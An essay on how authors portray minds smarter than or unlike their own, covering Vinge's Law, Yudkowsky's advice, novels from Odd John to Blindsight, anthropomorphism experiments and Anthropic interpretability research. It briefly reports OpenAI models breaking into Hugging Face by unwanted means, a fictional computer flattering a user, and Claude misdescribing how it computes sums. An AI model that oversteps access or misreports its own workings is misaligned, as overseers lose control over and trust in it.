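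Pillman's own theory is weaker than it looks. When his drinking companion objects that a picnic doesn't explain why machinery is still moving in a ruined factory, Pillman suggests that a little girl dropped her clockwork doll. A theory that can explain any fact this easily predicts nothing, and he himself calls it more an impression than a hypothesis.

The plot doesn't depend on the answer to the third question. Even if somebody proved that the aliens had come to study us, Schuhart's daughter would still be changing and he would still need money. Strange Horizons makes the related point that a reader has to ask what the Zone means to the characters as well as to the authors.

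The hardest case is the wishing machine, which Schuhart sets out to reach in the last chapter. It could easily have been a deus ex machina. The Strugatskys end *Roadside Picnic* as he asks for happiness for everyone, before it is clear whether the machine grants it. Readers who wanted to know can fairly complain, though Schuhart doesn't know either.

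## Writing the thoughts and plans of a superior mind

Redrick Schuhart never finds out how the aliens think, so he can't explain it. But when a genius tells her own story, the author has to put her reasoning on the page. Vinge's Law, that a character can't be much smarter than the author, limits how good that reasoning can be, because the author would have to be as smart as the character to know how she would think.

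A writer can still invent a character who is faster and more accurate than they are. Somebody who can't shoot can describe an archer who hits a gnat's left eye from a hundred yards. Similarly, in Scholars Online's *The Sherlock Holmes Law*, a writer who is slow at calculus can invent a character who glances at an arch and knows the area under it, since the writer knows that the task is possible and what kind of answer it has. The essay's rule is that a character can't think anything the author can't, which is stricter than Vinge's Law. On this view, Sherlock Holmes is no smarter than Arthur Conan Doyle. Holmes observes more and reasons faster, and his conclusions are right because Doyle decides they are.

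### Yudkowsky's three devices

Yudkowsky worked on the problem while writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction in which Harry has had a scientific upbringing. One reader recalls him saying that if he had raised Hermione's intelligence as much as the other main characters', she would have surpassed him. He put his advice into a series of blog posts on writing intelligent characters, which *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* (katydee, 2014) announced as finished on LessWrong. The series describes three ways to partly get around the Law.

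The author can **plant the means of solution** in earlier chapters. Suppose a prisoner in a flooding cellar escapes by floating up to a hatch on empty wine casks. The author thought of the casks at leisure, then went back forty pages and had the butler complain about them. The prisoner has to pick them out from everything else in the cellar while the water rises. A composer of chess problems who works backwards from the checkmate has the same advantage over the solver, who has to work forwards.

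The author can **leave out problems the character can't solve**. A novelist who can't think of a way out of a prison cell can put the character in a different cell. The character seems able to handle anything because the reader never sees the problems the author discarded.

The author can also **declare that a good-looking plan works**. In real life, many excellent plans fail. A ten-step plan whose steps each have a 90 per cent chance of working succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. An author can write the successful case, and readers will credit the planner.

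These devices let a character show more intelligence than the author worked to put in, but Yudkowsky adds that "you cannot get something for nothing". He blames Hollywood's stock genius character on screenwriters who want to show brilliance without doing any thinking.

Each device can also make readers notice the author. Readers will find the casks too convenient unless the butler has his own reason to complain about them. They will stop believing in a heroine who always finds a clever way out, so she should sometimes fail at something that matters to her. A plan that works at every step looks lucky. It is harder to write a plan that goes wrong halfway and show her recovering, but it is more convincing.

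The reader also needs a fair chance. Yudkowsky's rules, as outlined in *On rationalist fiction* (2015), include showing readers the tools and rules of the world before the plot depends on them, even if the characters don't know about them yet. The author should also take readers through the reasoning behind every important decision, including the villain's. Larry Niven, the American author of *Ringworld*, thought this was much harder in science fiction. In his afterword to *The Long Arm of Gil Hamilton*, quoted in *larry niven on science fiction mysteries* (2009), he asked how readers can rule out time travel, a death wish sent through a locked door or an alien motive beyond human comprehension. He thought a fair puzzle was still possible, "with great difficulty". An author writing about a superior mind has to be especially careful, because readers can't rule out anything until they know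 what that mind can't do.

### An author's months and a character's seconds

Niven also pointed out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. If an author spends 40 hours on a decision and gives the character 20 seconds to make it, the character appears to think 7,200 times as fast as the author, which is what Vinge called weak superhumanity. At that speed, the character would do a year of the author's thinking in 73 minutes.

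No author can keep up that ratio for a whole book. A novelist who spends 4,000 hours on a story about one month has to account for roughly 480 of the character's waking hours, so the average ratio is only a little above 8. The novelist should therefore spend the 40 hours on a decision that changes the plot and skip routine events such as breakfast. Matching twenty seconds of thought by a mind that runs a million times faster than ours would take the author about 5,600 hours, or more than two and a half years of 40-hour weeks.

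Extra hours help an author only if they produce something new. In *HPMOR*, a 2025 interview about his novel, Yudkowsky told Gretta that somebody who thinks the same thoughts for longer won't necessarily reach a different conclusion. An author can use the time better by listing options the character should reject, looking for holes in the plan and asking specialists.

Readers can contribute hours of thought too. In Niven's novels, protectors are an immensely intelligent form of human being, and the symptoms of old age are an incomplete version of the change into one. In *Ladies and Gentlemen, Dr. Larry Niven*, a 2003 Slashdot interview, he says that fans have pointed out consequences he missed. For example, ordinary people have a weak sense of smell because protectors would otherwise go by smell, reject mates from outside the family and cause inbreeding. An author can put such ideas into the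 next book, so the characters in a long series can become cleverer than the author could make them alone.

Niven also made protectors easier to write by giving them a goal, which is to defend their descendants. Once an author has settled what a mind wants, the author only has to find a good way for it to achieve that. Niven called the original protectors "too reflexive", with intelligence but no wisdom.

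### Ideas the author doesn't have

More time won't give a character an idea that the author can't think of or find elsewhere. Scholars Online illustrates this with a story, possibly a legend, about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. When Gauss was a schoolboy, he had to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 as a punishment, and he answered 5,050 almost at once. He had noticed that 100 + 1, 99 + 2 and each similar pair make 101, and that there are 50 pairs.

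An author who didn't know the trick could add up the numbers in ten minutes and have the boy answer in one second. The boy would seem just as quick, but he couldn't explain his method when the teacher asked. The problem is harder when nobody has had the idea yet. A playwright in 1600 could have written a character who did sums very quickly, but not one who used calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed later that century. The character could only have announced a wonderful new method without explaining it.

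Authors who write a superior mind from inside nearly always have to name an idea somewhere, or describe its effect, without giving the idea itself. But they can borrow ideas that others have found. Few children would discover Gauss's trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, but most readers can follow it in a few seconds. An idea that is hard to find but easy to follow is ideal for a superior character, because readers can see for themselves that it is clever.

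### Odd John and his biographer

Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) gives readers only partial access to the thoughts of John Wainwright, a boy born with a superhuman mind. The narrator, a journalist who knows the family, reports long conversations in which John explains what he thinks of people and what he plans to do. John calls the narrator Fido, so Stapledon compared people with dogs about fifty years before Vinge did.

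Stapledon shows John's growing ability mainly through John's changing interests. John takes up mathematics as a small child, turns to burglary, and then makes a fortune from inventions and investments. After a time alone in the Scottish wilderness, he comes back with spiritual concerns that he can hardly put into words. He finds others of his kind and founds a colony with them on a Pacific island. Fido understands less at each stage. He can tell whether an invention makes money, but he admits that he cannot tell whether the colony's spiritual work is profound.

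Some of John's superiority comes from telepathy, which he uses to find the others, rather than from thinking. *Supersmart* (Killus, 2007) mentions psychic powers as one of the things that confuse stories about superhuman intelligence. Stapledon had a doctorate in philosophy, and John sounds like a well-read philosopher of the 1930s when he explains what is wrong with civilisation.

John seems least human in his morals. As a boy he kills a policeman who had been his friend, because the man catches him burgling a house. Later, the colonists clear their island by inducing the people who live there to die. Fido is horrified but never quite condemns him. Writing this took nerve rather than superhuman intellect, because Stapledon had to let an admirable character do terrible things calmly. The colonists destroy themselves and the island when warships come for them, and the reader never sees the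 work John thought most important.

### Charlie Gordon's progress reports

Daniel Keyes expanded "Flowers for Algernon" into a novel in 1966, seven years after the short story. In both, Charlie Gordon writes progress reports for his doctors before and after an operation that makes him a genius. He misspells "progress report" at the top of the first one. When he learns about commas, he scatters them through every sentence, and the next day he discovers the other punctuation marks and uses them all at once. Soon his punctuation is correct and his sentences grow longer. Readers can see his intelligence increase through his writing, without being told his test scores.

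At the start, readers also understand Charlie's life better than he does. They see that the men at work are laughing at him, while he thinks they are his friends. Later he remembers the same jokes and understands them. Keyes has put readers in the position of the superior mind, so when Charlie overtakes his doctors, readers already know what it is like to understand more than someone else does.

Charlie's intelligence is below or close to Keyes's for most of the story, but Keyes still had to guess at his thoughts, because the rule about unthinkable thoughts may also limit how well authors can portray minds much slower than their own.

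Charlie is more intelligent than Keyes, his author, for only a few pages. He reads research in languages that the professor in charge can't read, and finds that artificially raised intelligence declines at a rate proportional to the size of the increase. Keyes can state this discovery in one sentence because it is simple, but the proof is in a separate paper that Charlie sends to the doctors and readers don't see. Charlie's mind then declines as he predicted and his spelling mistakes return, which makes the story a tragic version of Vinge's senile superman.

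### Two geniuses in "Understand"

Leon Greco, the narrator of Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991), does not lose his heightened intelligence. He suffers brain damage after falling through ice, and doctors inject him with a hormone that regrows his neurons. The treatment makes him far more intelligent than he was before the accident, and he steals another dose.

The story begins with nightmares and ordinary talk with doctors. Greco notices that he remembers and reads unusually well, and he soon outwits the Central Intelligence Agency. As his mind improves, his sentences become more abstract, and he uses more words from mathematics, linguistics and programming. Other people almost disappear from his account, except as bodies whose feelings he can read at a glance. Eventually he observes his own mind as if it were a program and begins to rewrite it.

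Chiang leaves out more than Keyes does. Greco designs a language that can express everything he knows, but the reader sees only his English account of what it lets him do. Greco can also control his own body in great detail, which is closer to a superpower than to intelligence. The story remains convincing largely because readers can follow and approve of his early steps, such as escaping from the agents.

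Chiang also gives Greco an equal in Reynolds, another patient, who announces himself through a message hidden in share prices. Greco wants understanding for its own sake and Reynolds wants to save the world, so neither is simply the villain. They fight mostly in their heads, each looking for a way to damage the other's mind while defending his own. Reynolds wins by saying the word "Understand", which sets off something he has already planted in Greco. Greco works out how the word operates, and doing so kills him. Chiang ends the story there, without revealing what the fatal idea is.

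### How an inside view fails

Screenwriters often give a genius facts instead of judgement. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares complain that Hollywood's clever characters have memorised scientific trivia, and sometimes have a British accent or a hopeless love life, but seldom predict anything correctly or choose a plan that works. A reader can detect this failure by ignoring the facts and asking whether the character has made any decision better than other people would have. Killus describes a version in which the author gives one character the talents of several prodigies. The hero of *Good Will Hunting* is a mathematical genius who is good in a bar fight, and he has a perfect memory and apparently a complete understanding of everything he reads, which lets him humiliate a student who merely recites textbooks. The television series *Numb3rs* got its mathematics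 about right, but no single mathematician would be an expert in so many applied fields.

Some authors hide clues from readers, so the detective knows more than readers do but may not reason any better. This mistake is easy to make when a genius narrates, because the narration has to leave out her thoughts about her plan until it succeeds. Withholding the plan is fair if readers have already seen everything she based it on.

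Gadgets can also take the place of thought. A reader can test for this by imagining someone else using the equipment. If a well-trained assistant with Batman's car and belt could do what Batman does, the author has shown that Batman is rich and well trained, but not that he is unusually intelligent.

The most common failure is probably making characters stupid to suit the plot, and it can affect the superior mind as well as its enemies. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI told to bring about world peace decides to exterminate humanity. It lifts a city into the sky with rockets to drop it like a meteor, and defends it with flying robots that the heroes can fight hand to hand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if much of the audience can think of a better plan, a dangerously clever machine would have thought of it too. In December 2024 they asked GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT,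 whether Ultron had more effective methods, and it produced a long list. They expected critics to object that GPT-4o got its ideas from the internet, and answered that Ultron could have read the internet too.

Yudkowsky and Soares take their standard for a superior mind from chess, where a bad-looking move by a much stronger player, such as Deep Blue, usually means that the observer has missed something. They call one player "efficient" relative to another if the weaker player can't predict any of the ways in which the stronger one will go wrong. This standard is hard for a novelist to meet, since any of a popular book's thousands of readers may spot a flaw in the superior mind's plans. An author can meet it more easily by giving the superior mind only a few plans and testing each one on several people before publication.

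A villain that efficient may leave the heroes no chance. Yudkowsky told Gretta that beginners respond to an overpowered character by adding weaknesses, and advised them to strengthen the opposition instead. Rather than make his brilliant Harry hopeless with emotions, he let Hermione beat Harry in every class except broomstick riding, made one teacher an older, wiser and more evil version of Harry, and gave the headmaster, Dumbledore, access to prophecies. Prophecies are easy to write because the author already knows how the story ends, and they explain some of Dumbledore's odd behaviour in retrospect.

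An ordinary opponent can also be a specialist. Killus admired Mickey Spillane's *The Twisted Thing*, in which the detective Mike Hammer almost keeps up with an artificially brilliant boy because Hammer knows crime so well. *On rationalist fiction* notes that clear thinking requires food, energy and freedom from stress, so a character who lacks them may reasonably make bad decisions. It adds that a story in which everyone always decides well becomes as predictable as a board game.

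Finally, Killus noticed that characters who become brilliant often adopt the views of the author, of Campbell, or of the average reader of Campbell's magazine. When Stirling Silliphant adapted "Flowers for Algernon" for the cinema, he gave Charlie the liberal clichés of the mid-1960s. Robert Heinlein's story "Gulf" includes a language that improves thinking because it follows General Semantics, a theory about language and thought that was fashionable among science fiction fans. Readers can check for this problem by looking for a conclusion that the author would dislike. An author who finds none in the manuscript could give the genius the best available case for a view the author rejects, and let the genius win the argument.

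### Whether an AI collaborator relaxes the Law

When an author works with an AI, the Law should apply to both minds together. At the very least, the AI lets more work go into a plan. An author can ask it for twenty objections and get them in a minute. It can also play the opponents, so the heroine has to answer moves her author didn't choose, which makes it harder to give her only convenient problems. GPT-4o's list of better plans for Ultron suggests that even a 2024 model could have caught the flaw the film's writers left in.

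AI systems now find some ideas that people haven't had, including AlphaZero's queen sacrifices and many of the results that OpenAI published in October. An author could give a character a thought beyond the author's own by copying one of those proofs into the character's notebook, but neither the author nor most readers could tell the proof from nonsense. With such help, a character's visible thinking is limited less by what the author can invent than by what readers can follow in the space available. The most useful thing an AI could find for a novelist is therefore an idea like Gauss's trick, which readers can follow quickly, though the author would still have to recognise it.

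Researchers have also tested AI on the writing itself. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini worked from the same instructions. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

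Readers compared a human excerpt with an AI one without knowing which was which. They chose which excerpt was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The 28 expert readers were the MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and the other 516 were college-educated members of the public. Together they made 10,920 judgements. The table shows roughly how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

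| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Public | Closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| Public | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. They describe the experts' preference for human writing in the first round as six- to eight-fold, and the public's later preference for the AI's style as an odds ratio of 16.65. Each ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI by the odds that they choose the human in the same comparisons, so it counts the same preference twice. If readers choose the AI 80 times in 100, the odds are 4 for the AI and 1/4 for the human, and the ratio is 16. The percentages in the instructions-only column come from reversing this calculation.

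The experts' change of mind is still striking. Before the extra training, they penalised excerpts that a detection program could recognise as AI, partly because of clichés. The program recognised 97 per cent of the excerpts written before the training but only 3 per cent of those written after it. Members of the public hardly agreed with one another about quality in either round. Their agreement was about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so the figures for the public are averages of very different tastes.

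The study's main limitation for writing a superior character is that the writers and the AI received a detailed description of the content beforehand. They had to find the words, the voice and the angle, but they didn't have to invent a plan or an idea, and no reader judged whether anyone in an excerpt was clever. A 450-word excerpt is also too short to plant a detail and use it forty pages later. The result might help an author who wants a narrator's voice to change gradually, as Charlie Gordon's does. But an AI trained on Margaret Atwood's books learns to imitate a human writer's voice.

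AI may even pull an author's ideas towards the ordinary. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which reliance on AI made writers' stories more alike. They also quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who called ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". A superior mind has to think of something most people wouldn't, but an author who accepts the AI's first suggestion will probably get the plan that readers expect.

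A similar experiment could test the Law more directly. Researchers could ask authors, some with AI and some without, to write a difficult problem and a superior character's solution to it. Readers would try to solve the problem before reading the character's solution, then judge whether that solution works. The character would be most convincing as a genius if few readers had found the solution themselves but nearly all accepted it.

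## Writing minds less human than today's AI

An author can make a character cleverer without making it stranger. In *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie Gordon comes to read research that his professor can't, but he is still hurt when he remembers how his workmates laughed at him. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but has no motives or speech that a novelist could use.

Capability is how many kinds of problem a mind can solve and how hard those problems are. Human-likeness is how closely its motives, speech and ways of thinking resemble a person's. Each can be high or low regardless of the other, so minds fall into four groups. The fictional examples in the table include the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, the clever but unconscious aliens called scramblers in Peter Watts's *Blindsight*, and the childlike software pets called digients in Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of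 Software Objects*.

| | Much like a person | Little like a person |
|---|---|---|
| **More capable than people** | Fiction: Leon Greco in "Understand". Real: language models, at some tasks | Fiction: the ocean, the scramblers. Real: AlphaZero, at chess |
| **Less capable than people** | Fiction: the digients. Real: a toddler | Fiction: the uploaded lobsters in *Accelerando*. Real: a colony of bees |

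These placements are approximate. Language models prove theorems that most people can't and fail at tasks that a child can do, and they resemble people most clearly in their speech. A mind can also speak like a person without having human motives. Golem XIV lectures in good prose but shares little with its audience except curiosity.

Vinge's Law limits how capable a character can be, but not how strange. A mind no cleverer than a wasp's could be utterly unlike ours without being too intelligent for an author to write. Yet most aliens, gods and robots in fiction think much like their authors, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

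### Why language models sound like people

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and doing this well takes more than grammar. If the text is a letter from a landlord to a tenant who owes three months' rent, a model will predict the next line better if it keeps track of who is writing, what he wants and how angry he has become. After training on an enormous number of such passages, it can write as the landlord, the tenant or a poet who sympathizes with both.

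According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a pretrained model has no stable identity until further training teaches it to act as an AI assistant, in this case one named Claude. Anthropic decides how the assistant should behave, and it has good commercial reasons to make it pleasant. The model learned human speech from its pretraining data, but the company chose its personality and could have trained the same model to be sarcastic instead.

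Science fiction had led people to expect machines less human than today's AI. In Isaac Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an irritated engineer tells a robot to go and lose itself, so it hides among dozens of identical robots. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew without raising his voice. HAL shows more feeling than the astronauts do, and he tells the one shutting him down that he is afraid, but people remember him as the model of a cold machine.

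Robots in fiction usually calculated perfectly and stumbled over jokes, sarcasm and grief, whereas the first popular chatbots could write a passable letter of condolence but got long multiplications wrong. Still, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July resembled fiction's literal-minded machines. They pursued a task by means nobody had wanted, much as HAL pursued his mission.

### The stories that came closest

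A few authors did expect machines that learn from people. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (November 2026), Yu ranked well-known stories by how closely they matched the AI that companies built. He scored each story from 0 to 5 on 15 features in three groups: how people made the AI, what it could do and how people used it. The table shows his top five, with each group marked out of 10 and the total out of 100.

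| Story | Making | Abilities | Use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 |
| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 |
| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 |

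The order depends partly on how much each group counts. Yu's totals fit weights of roughly 40, 35 and 25 per cent. With equal weights, Chiang would still rank first of the five, but Hertling would move from last to second. Yu also chose the features after he knew how AI had turned out, so the ranking measures resemblance to actual AI more than foresight. He agrees with Ursula K. Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts.

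In four of the five stories, the machine improves because somebody teaches or corrects it. In *Aurora*, an engineer asks a starship's computer to write an account of the voyage and criticises it until it learns what to leave out. In Heinlein's novel, a computer called Mike can run the Moon's machinery but can't tell whether a joke is funny. Two friends grade his jokes separately, and where they disagree, Mike tends to side with the newer friend. Yu suspects that Mike is telling her what she wants to hear, a familiar fault in today's assistants. All five stories score zero for machines that make research discoveries, the ability that has surprised mathematicians most this year.

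In Chiang's novella, a company called Blue Gamma hires Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, to raise digients in a virtual world. She rewards and corrects them for years while they learn to talk. The company fails, the virtual world goes out of date, and Ana and a colleague, Derek, look for money to move the digients to a new one. Human-likeness is a commercial decision here too, because Blue Gamma wants its pets to be lovable. A minor character, a hobbyist, raises digients apart from people, hoping they will develop an alien culture, but he finds few others who want that.

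Chiang keeps the digients well below human ability, so he can write their conversation easily. The drama comes from what people owe them. Another company wants to turn copies of them into sexual companions, and Ana and Derek disagree about whether a digient can consent to that. Ana concludes that a mind needs years of experience to become like a person and that nobody can shorten the process. Real developers did shorten it, by training on the recorded experience of millions of people. Yu therefore gives the novella 2 out of 5 for training data and 1 for scale.

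### Why invented minds turn into people

People need very little prompting to see persons in things. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students at Smith College a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. All the others saw living things, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story.

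The two psychologists told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked about the shapes' characters. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and half said two men were fighting over a woman. Forty-four more saw the film backwards, and all but two still described human actions, though they agreed much less about the plot.

The animators moved the shapes in ways that look like chasing and hiding, so the film doesn't show that people see a person in every movement. But even Heider and Simmel described the scenes in their paper with words such as "fight" and "chases", because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow. An author describing an alien's movements will be tempted to use such words for the same reason, and readers will imagine a person even if the author avoids them.

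Inventing a body is similarly difficult. Kujundzic's *The Role of Mental Variation in Cognitive Science* describes the first of the psychologist Thomas Ward's experiments, published in 1994. Ward asked 50 college students to imagine a planet much like Earth and draw an animal that lived there. Most drew a symmetrical creature with at least one familiar sense organ and one familiar kind of limb. When students in these experiments had to draw a second member of the same species, they usually changed little except its size.

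Earthlike animals are a reasonable guess for an Earthlike planet, but in a later experiment of the same kind, 45 of 71 students said they had started from particular Earth animals even though the planet was very different from Earth. Telling people to use their wildest imagination made little difference, and science fiction authors' creatures showed the same pattern. In another experiment, students gave extraterrestrials a more human form when the creatures had to be intelligent than when their abilities were unspecified. This is even more discouraging for anyone writing about superior minds, because people seem to imagine other human traits when they imagine intelligence.

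The best evidence about minds, rather than bodies, comes from religion. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, asked 18 students what they believed God was like, if he exists. Seventeen said he knows everything and can do several mental tasks at once. None of those who answered the question about his location said he is in only one place at a time.

The same students also heard eight short stories about God. In one, God is answering a prayer in another part of the world when a boy drowning in a river starts to pray, and before long God pushes a rock aside to free the boy's leg. The students then had to say whether particular statements had been in the story, such as the false one that God had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy. They were right about ordinary details 86 per cent of the time, but only 39 per cent of the time about statements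 that gave God human limits. They often remembered God as doing one thing at a time, though nearly all of them professed to believe in a God without such limits.

Barrett and Keil also tried the stories with a computer in God's place. Uncomp is a machine from the year 4093 that covers the whole Earth with tiny sensors, reads minds and does many things at once. Fifteen students heard its description twice, and nearly all got full marks in a quiz on it. But they correctly judged only 49 per cent of the statements that gave it human limits, compared with 82 per cent of the ordinary ones. Some remembered it moving from place to place, which they had just agreed it couldn't do.

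To rule out bad memory, the two psychologists let 81 other students consult the printed stories as they answered. The table shows each group's accuracy on the human limits as a percentage of its accuracy on ordinary details. A score of 100 would mean human limits caused no extra mistakes.

| Main character in the stories | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46 |
| God, with an instruction to think of him as "radically different from a human" | 56 |
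| God | 62 |
| God, after the students had rated a list of his powers | 77 |
| Three invented beings, with a written list of their powers | 93 |

The differences among the three lowest scores were too small to be statistically reliable, so the students treated God much as they treated Superman. Telling them that he was radically different didn't help. A list of specific powers that readers could check at any time almost removed the problem.

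In a last experiment, 13 new students retold four of the stories in their own words. In one story, God is listening to two birds when a jet lands and drowns out their singing. One student wrote that the noise was so loud that God couldn't hear the birds, which isn't in the story. Half of the 52 retellings added a human limit of this kind, and 12 of the 13 students added one at least once. Barrett and Keil didn't report what these students believed about God, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the retellings contradicted their beliefs. The stories also encourage readers to imagine God with human limits, since the one about the birds has God "finish" listening to them. But readers made fewer of these mistakes about the invented beings in stories worded in almost the same way, so the wording can't explain most of the effect.

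Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) reviewed later research on how people think about God's mind. Adults distinguish it from human minds when asked directly, but they do so far less in their indirect responses, which children's ideas often match. This suggests that people start by thinking of God's mind as human, and that the theology they learn afterwards does not fully replace that idea.

### A bat's point of view and a story's needs

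In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel explained why effort alone may not be enough to imagine a mind unlike ours. A bat navigates by the echoes of its own cries, and no human sense works much like that. Someone who imagines hanging upside down and catching insects in their mouth learns only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought human experience doesn't give us the material to imagine that.

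James Wallace Harris, writing on Classics of Science Fiction, is more hopeful, because an author can study a creature's senses without being able to imagine its life. He also points out that some people detect four primary colours where most detect three, so a few new senses have human precedents. Nagel could accept this, since he never denied that we can learn about bats by studying them from outside. Nagel's argument matters most to an author who wants such a creature to narrate.

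Even an author who could think like a bat would have trouble turning those thoughts into a story. Literary Hub's *But Where's Its Anus?* describes how science fiction expects its aliens both to be truly alien and to serve some purpose for the characters or readers. These aims conflict because a plot needs somebody who wants something, a scene needs a place and a time, and dialogue needs speakers who take turns. Barrett and Keil's students gave God very similar limits, imagining him in one location, doing one task at a time, with hearing that a jet could overwhelm.

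### An ocean and a voice

In *Solaris* (1961), Lem gave up on dialogue with the alien. An ocean covers most of a planet and keeps it in a stable orbit around two suns, which nothing lifeless should be able to do. People have studied the ocean for generations and filled libraries with descriptions of the huge shapes it throws up, but never exchanged an idea with it. Soon after the psychologist Kris Kelvin arrives at the research station, he wakes to find his wife Harey beside him, though she killed herself years before. The ocean has apparently made her from his memories. Her dress has no working fastenings, so he has to cut it open.

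Unlike the ocean, Harey is human in nearly every way a reader can see. She talks, suffers and wants to stay with Kelvin, and she eventually learns what she is and arranges her own destruction. Yet an inhuman process made her, and she can't explain how. Lem never reveals whether the ocean meant her as a gift, an experiment or nothing at all. Today's readers have met something comparable to Harey in the language model, an agreeable speaker that an automatic procedure has built out of human records.

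With this method, the human half of the story can take over. The 1972 and 2002 film adaptations of the novel both put Kelvin's marriage at the centre. After the second, Lem complained that he had called his book *Solaris* and not "Love in Outer Space". The films had turned a story about an alien ocean into a human drama, much as viewers saw human drama in Heider and Simmel's moving triangles.

In *Blindsight* (2006), a novel by the Canadian marine biologist Peter Watts, a small crew travels to the edge of the solar system to investigate an enormous object called Rorschach. It greets them in fluent English learned from human broadcasts, but the ship's linguist decides that it doesn't understand what it is saying. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rule book. People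 outside would think he understood Chinese.

The scramblers in Rorschach are highly intelligent but not self-aware. The title of Peter Watts's novel, *Blindsight*, refers to people with damage to the brain's visual areas who insist that they can't see but can point correctly to objects in front of them. Watts extends this lack of awareness to a whole species. He presents consciousness as an unnecessary, wasteful trait that happened to evolve on Earth. The scramblers treat human conversation, with its constant talk about the self, as an attack intended to waste their time.

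Watts makes the scramblers believable by giving them specific powers, as Barrett and Keil did with their invented beings. A scrambler can detect the tiny jumps of a person's eyes and move only during them, when the brain briefly stops taking in the scene, so the person looks straight at it and doesn't see it. It also has the one motive every organism needs, self-protection. The rest of the story depends on the human characters, though Watts has them explain his theory to one another at length. The narrator, Siri Keeton, lost half his brain to surgery as a child and reports accurately on people whose feelings he doesn't share, which makes him an uncomfortable halfway case between the humans and the scramblers.

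In 2006, a fluent speaker that might not understand anything was an exotic idea. Now people plan their holidays with chatbots that fit that description, and readers will take an alien written this way for one. Fluent speech no longer separates human minds from others, so a stranger mind has to differ from us in some other way.

### What lies beneath the speech

It is disputed whether language models are human-like only in their speech, and researchers have begun to look inside them for evidence. In one ambitious attempt, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Anthropic, starts from the global workspace theory of the brain. On this theory, many specialised processes run side by side without our awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space that the other processes can access.

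A language model handles text in a series of stages called layers. At each one, it holds a long list of numbers, h, for every fragment of text. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in h at a given layer would alter the model's final numbers, both at that point in the text and at every later one. They averaged this over a thousand passages to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Multiplying h by J, and then by the table U that the model itself uses to turn its final numbers into words, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, the formula is:

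scores = U × J × h

The highest-scoring words are those the model tends to say sooner or later when it is in that state, whether or not it is about to say them. The researchers call these readings the contents of the J-space.

The researchers then changed the contents of the J-space. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space before it answers, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. When they removed the strongest contents, Claude still spoke fluently and picked facts out of passages, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero.

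Some of the results look very human. Claude can hold citrus fruits in mind while copying out a sentence about a painting. If somebody tells it not to think of something, the forbidden word grows stronger than if nobody had mentioned it, as it does for people who try not to think of a white bear. Sometimes the word "damn" appears too. Nobody designed the J-space. It formed during pretraining, and further training gave it a point of view. When a user mentions taking a dose of medicine without realising it is dangerous, the words "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the finished assistant while it is still reading, but in the pretrained model they appear only when it begins to write a reply.

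Other results point the other way. The J-space holds a few dozen concepts and accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues found no counterpart to the loops through which the brain's workspace sends information back to the processes that supplied it, and they don't know whether concepts compete for entry as sharply as they seem to in the brain. The method also favours finding human-like thoughts, because it detects only states that lead to words in the model's vocabulary, which people invented, and so would miss a concept that has no word.

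In an earlier study in 2025, a team at Anthropic that included Gurnee traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which it had learned from people, instead of the method it had learned on its own.

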